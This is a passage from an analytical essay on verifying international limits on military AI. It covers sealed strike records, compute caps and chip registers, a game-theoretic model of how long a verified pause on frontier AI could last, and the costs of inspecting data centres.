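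The seal does not help if the entry was false from the start. If the officer had entered "radar" at 09:42, the inspector would have received 4129 and every later check would have passed. Video makes such a lie harder because the officer would have to fake the footage too. A truthful record may also describe a hasty approval, but the recording would show how many seconds it took.

The seal also doesn't reveal a strike that nobody recorded. If the army launched a fourth drone at noon and logged nothing, the three hashes would still be consistent with each other. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann proposed putting a second glass box on the weapon. It would record each shot and receive the hash from the operator's console, so a shot without a matching hash would look suspicious.

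That works for an aircraft that fires a missile and returns, but the cheap attack drones used in Ukraine blow up, which would destroy the box. Inspectors would also have to register every remotely operated weapon and visit it periodically, and Ukraine alone makes millions of drones. A state that wanted to cheat could build some drones without boxes.

Inspectors would need outside evidence, such as wreckage or satellite pictures, to know that an unrecorded strike had happened. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections wherever states develop, make or store such weapons, and relying on national intelligence services to find large secret programmes. They judged that these measures would deter cheating, whose military benefits they called "uncertain and hypothetical". Both armies in Ukraine have since tested autonomous weapons, which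 makes those benefits less hypothetical.

The system would reveal less than an inspection of the software would. But each hash has a time attached, so a thief could see when and how often an army had fired, although Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database of hashes would contain no useful intelligence. Inspectors could reduce the danger by collecting the hashes only after a delay.

Sealed records would be especially useful alongside an incident agreement. If a government's drone hit the wrong side of a border, the government could open a single record to show which target its operator had chosen. States would first have to agree to keep such records, since the Geneva report of 2026 no longer mentions traceability.

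### Limits on computing power and registers of chips

Chips are easier to track than software, so some researchers want to control the computing power behind military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limits that apply only to military systems, with tamper-resistant equipment to monitor how much computing power each country uses for them. They suspect that computing power is more closely tied to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and they ask other researchers to test this hypothesis.

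Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the link between computing power and military capability is weak for small weapons. The Russian V2U drone seems to choose its targets with a small onboard computer. A limit on computing power might restrict a large model that plans a campaign, but it would probably not restrict the software a drone uses to identify a truck.

A broader scheme would cover all advanced AI, whoever uses it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one example, Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They would pause development of the most advanced AI in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited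 facilities.

Inspectors could detect undeclared chips in a data centre they visited, or a large training run in one that was supposed to be idle. They would miss a secret facility that nobody suspected. They would also miss an army adapting a finished model for targeting, since this generally takes far less computing power than training one from scratch.

### Why a verified pause may not last

Even good monitoring of data centres might work only for a limited time. Gan, an economist, models two countries that have stopped improving their most advanced AI, with one six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own work before the follower overtakes it.

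If the follower started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It would take this long because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution disappears as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that started later would have more chips from its first day and would catch up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

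Gan then asks when cheating pays. In arbitrary units, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, both end up in the open race. With p as the chance of discovery, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed.

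Each country loses 27 × m through monitoring and gains 1.5 by avoiding the race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a warning time of at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
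|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree. A two-month delay between discovery and restart would shorten the original 18.9 months to 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and could last 25.5 months. If the rivals had equal computing power, a follower six months behind could catch up in only 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original cost.

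These dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the values and costs himself. They may be too optimistic in some ways. Monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would still miss 68 per cent of attempts, and a government that feared for its survival would want much better odds. The model also includes only the financial cost of inspections, not the military secrets they might reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

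The model may also be too pessimistic, because it counts being overtaken, even briefly, as a strategic defeat. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start and overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level of AI first.

The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. When chips accumulate during a pause, each side has less warning of a breakout. An agreement that also froze computing power would remove this cause, but civilian industry would have to stop expanding its data centres. For autonomous drones, the warning could be very short from the start, because an army that already has the aircraft may only need to install new software.

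Inspections also show what a government is doing now, which may be a poor guide to what it will do once it is stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is convincing only if the country would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains might be enormous. Officials and their aims also change. But Patell and Guest add that rivals may need less reassurance if they are unsure whether AI could ever give one country such power.

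### Is verification impossible?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, the consultant Dasdan (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". He argues that anyone can copy a trained model instantly, that developers can train models in secret, and that testing for a dangerous ability requires building a system that has it. If he is right, inspectors could not enforce even a short pause.

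Whether he is right depends on what the inspectors have to prove. Nobody has a reliable way to show that a drone contains no hidden autonomous mode, and Gubrud and Altmann agree with him on this. Inspectors can sometimes show who ordered a particular strike, provided that the army recorded it honestly. Training one of the most advanced models leaves physical traces that copying a model does not, because it takes a large number of specialised chips, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity.

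Dasdan himself lists chip tracking among measures that could give "partial" enforcement. He expects it to become less effective because better methods let developers train equally capable models on fewer chips, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did so in early 2025. That is a good reason to expect verification to weaken, which Gan also expects for a different reason, but it does not make verification impossible. Dasdan also objects that a data centre's electricity use proves little, since the owner could claim to be mining cryptocurrency. The objection holds for someone reading the meter from outside, but an inspector inside the building could look at the machines.

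Calling verification "impossible" also holds it to too high a standard. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement never requires certain detection, and in Gan's example a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough.

Dasdan's main evidence is the growth of drone warfare in Ukraine, from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. But he notes that piloted drones are physically observable, so a lack of verification cannot explain why nobody limited them. Russia and Ukraine were at war and had no agreement on drones to verify. Their behaviour is better evidence that governments won't restrain themselves during a war.

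The Biological Weapons Convention gives more support to his pessimism. Fujimoto and Benz point out that decades of negotiation have failed to produce a formal system for verifying compliance, because the relevant research is spread across many private and public laboratories and most of it also has peaceful uses. They think military AI would probably be harder to verify. They still favour arms control, but concede that it may bring little security without credible verification.

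### What civilian monitoring would add, and what it would cost

A limit on military AI alone would leave a loophole, because a government could have a company train a model in a commercial data centre and then give it to the army. Negotiators had the same trouble with aircraft between the world wars. The United States ruled out direct limits on military planes because nobody could tell where the civilian industry ended and military use began. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a rival's weapons without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

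Counting chips in commercial data centres would narrow the loophole. These centres may also be easier to inspect than military bases. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be least dangerous where private firms own the sites, the sites play no part in national security, and a free press already reports much of what inspectors might see. American data centres meet these conditions better than Chinese ones, but even in American centres a company may run classified government work alongside work for banks and hospitals.

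Civilian logs, such as those the EU AI Act requires, would add less because they don't cover an army's use of the same model and foreign inspectors have no right to see them.

Monitoring on this scale would have drawbacks. An inspector who checked what a data centre was running might see people's private requests or a company's training methods, and could pass them to a competitor in the inspector's own country. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure of AI's military value will regulate too much, for example by stopping researchers from publishing or travelling. Controls on exports of AI hardware already exist. Partly to avoid such harm, Fujimoto and Benz would limit only military systems, but leaving out civilian systems would reopen the loophole.

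Inspectors could protect some of these secrets by learning less, as they did with the sensor at the missile factory. A similar device in a data centre might report only whether the chips had done a large training run, without revealing the data or the model. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything and tell the other country only whether the state was complying. Both countries would have to trust the third party or the maker of the device. Fujimoto and Benz consider it an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge to create a measuring system that every participant trusts.
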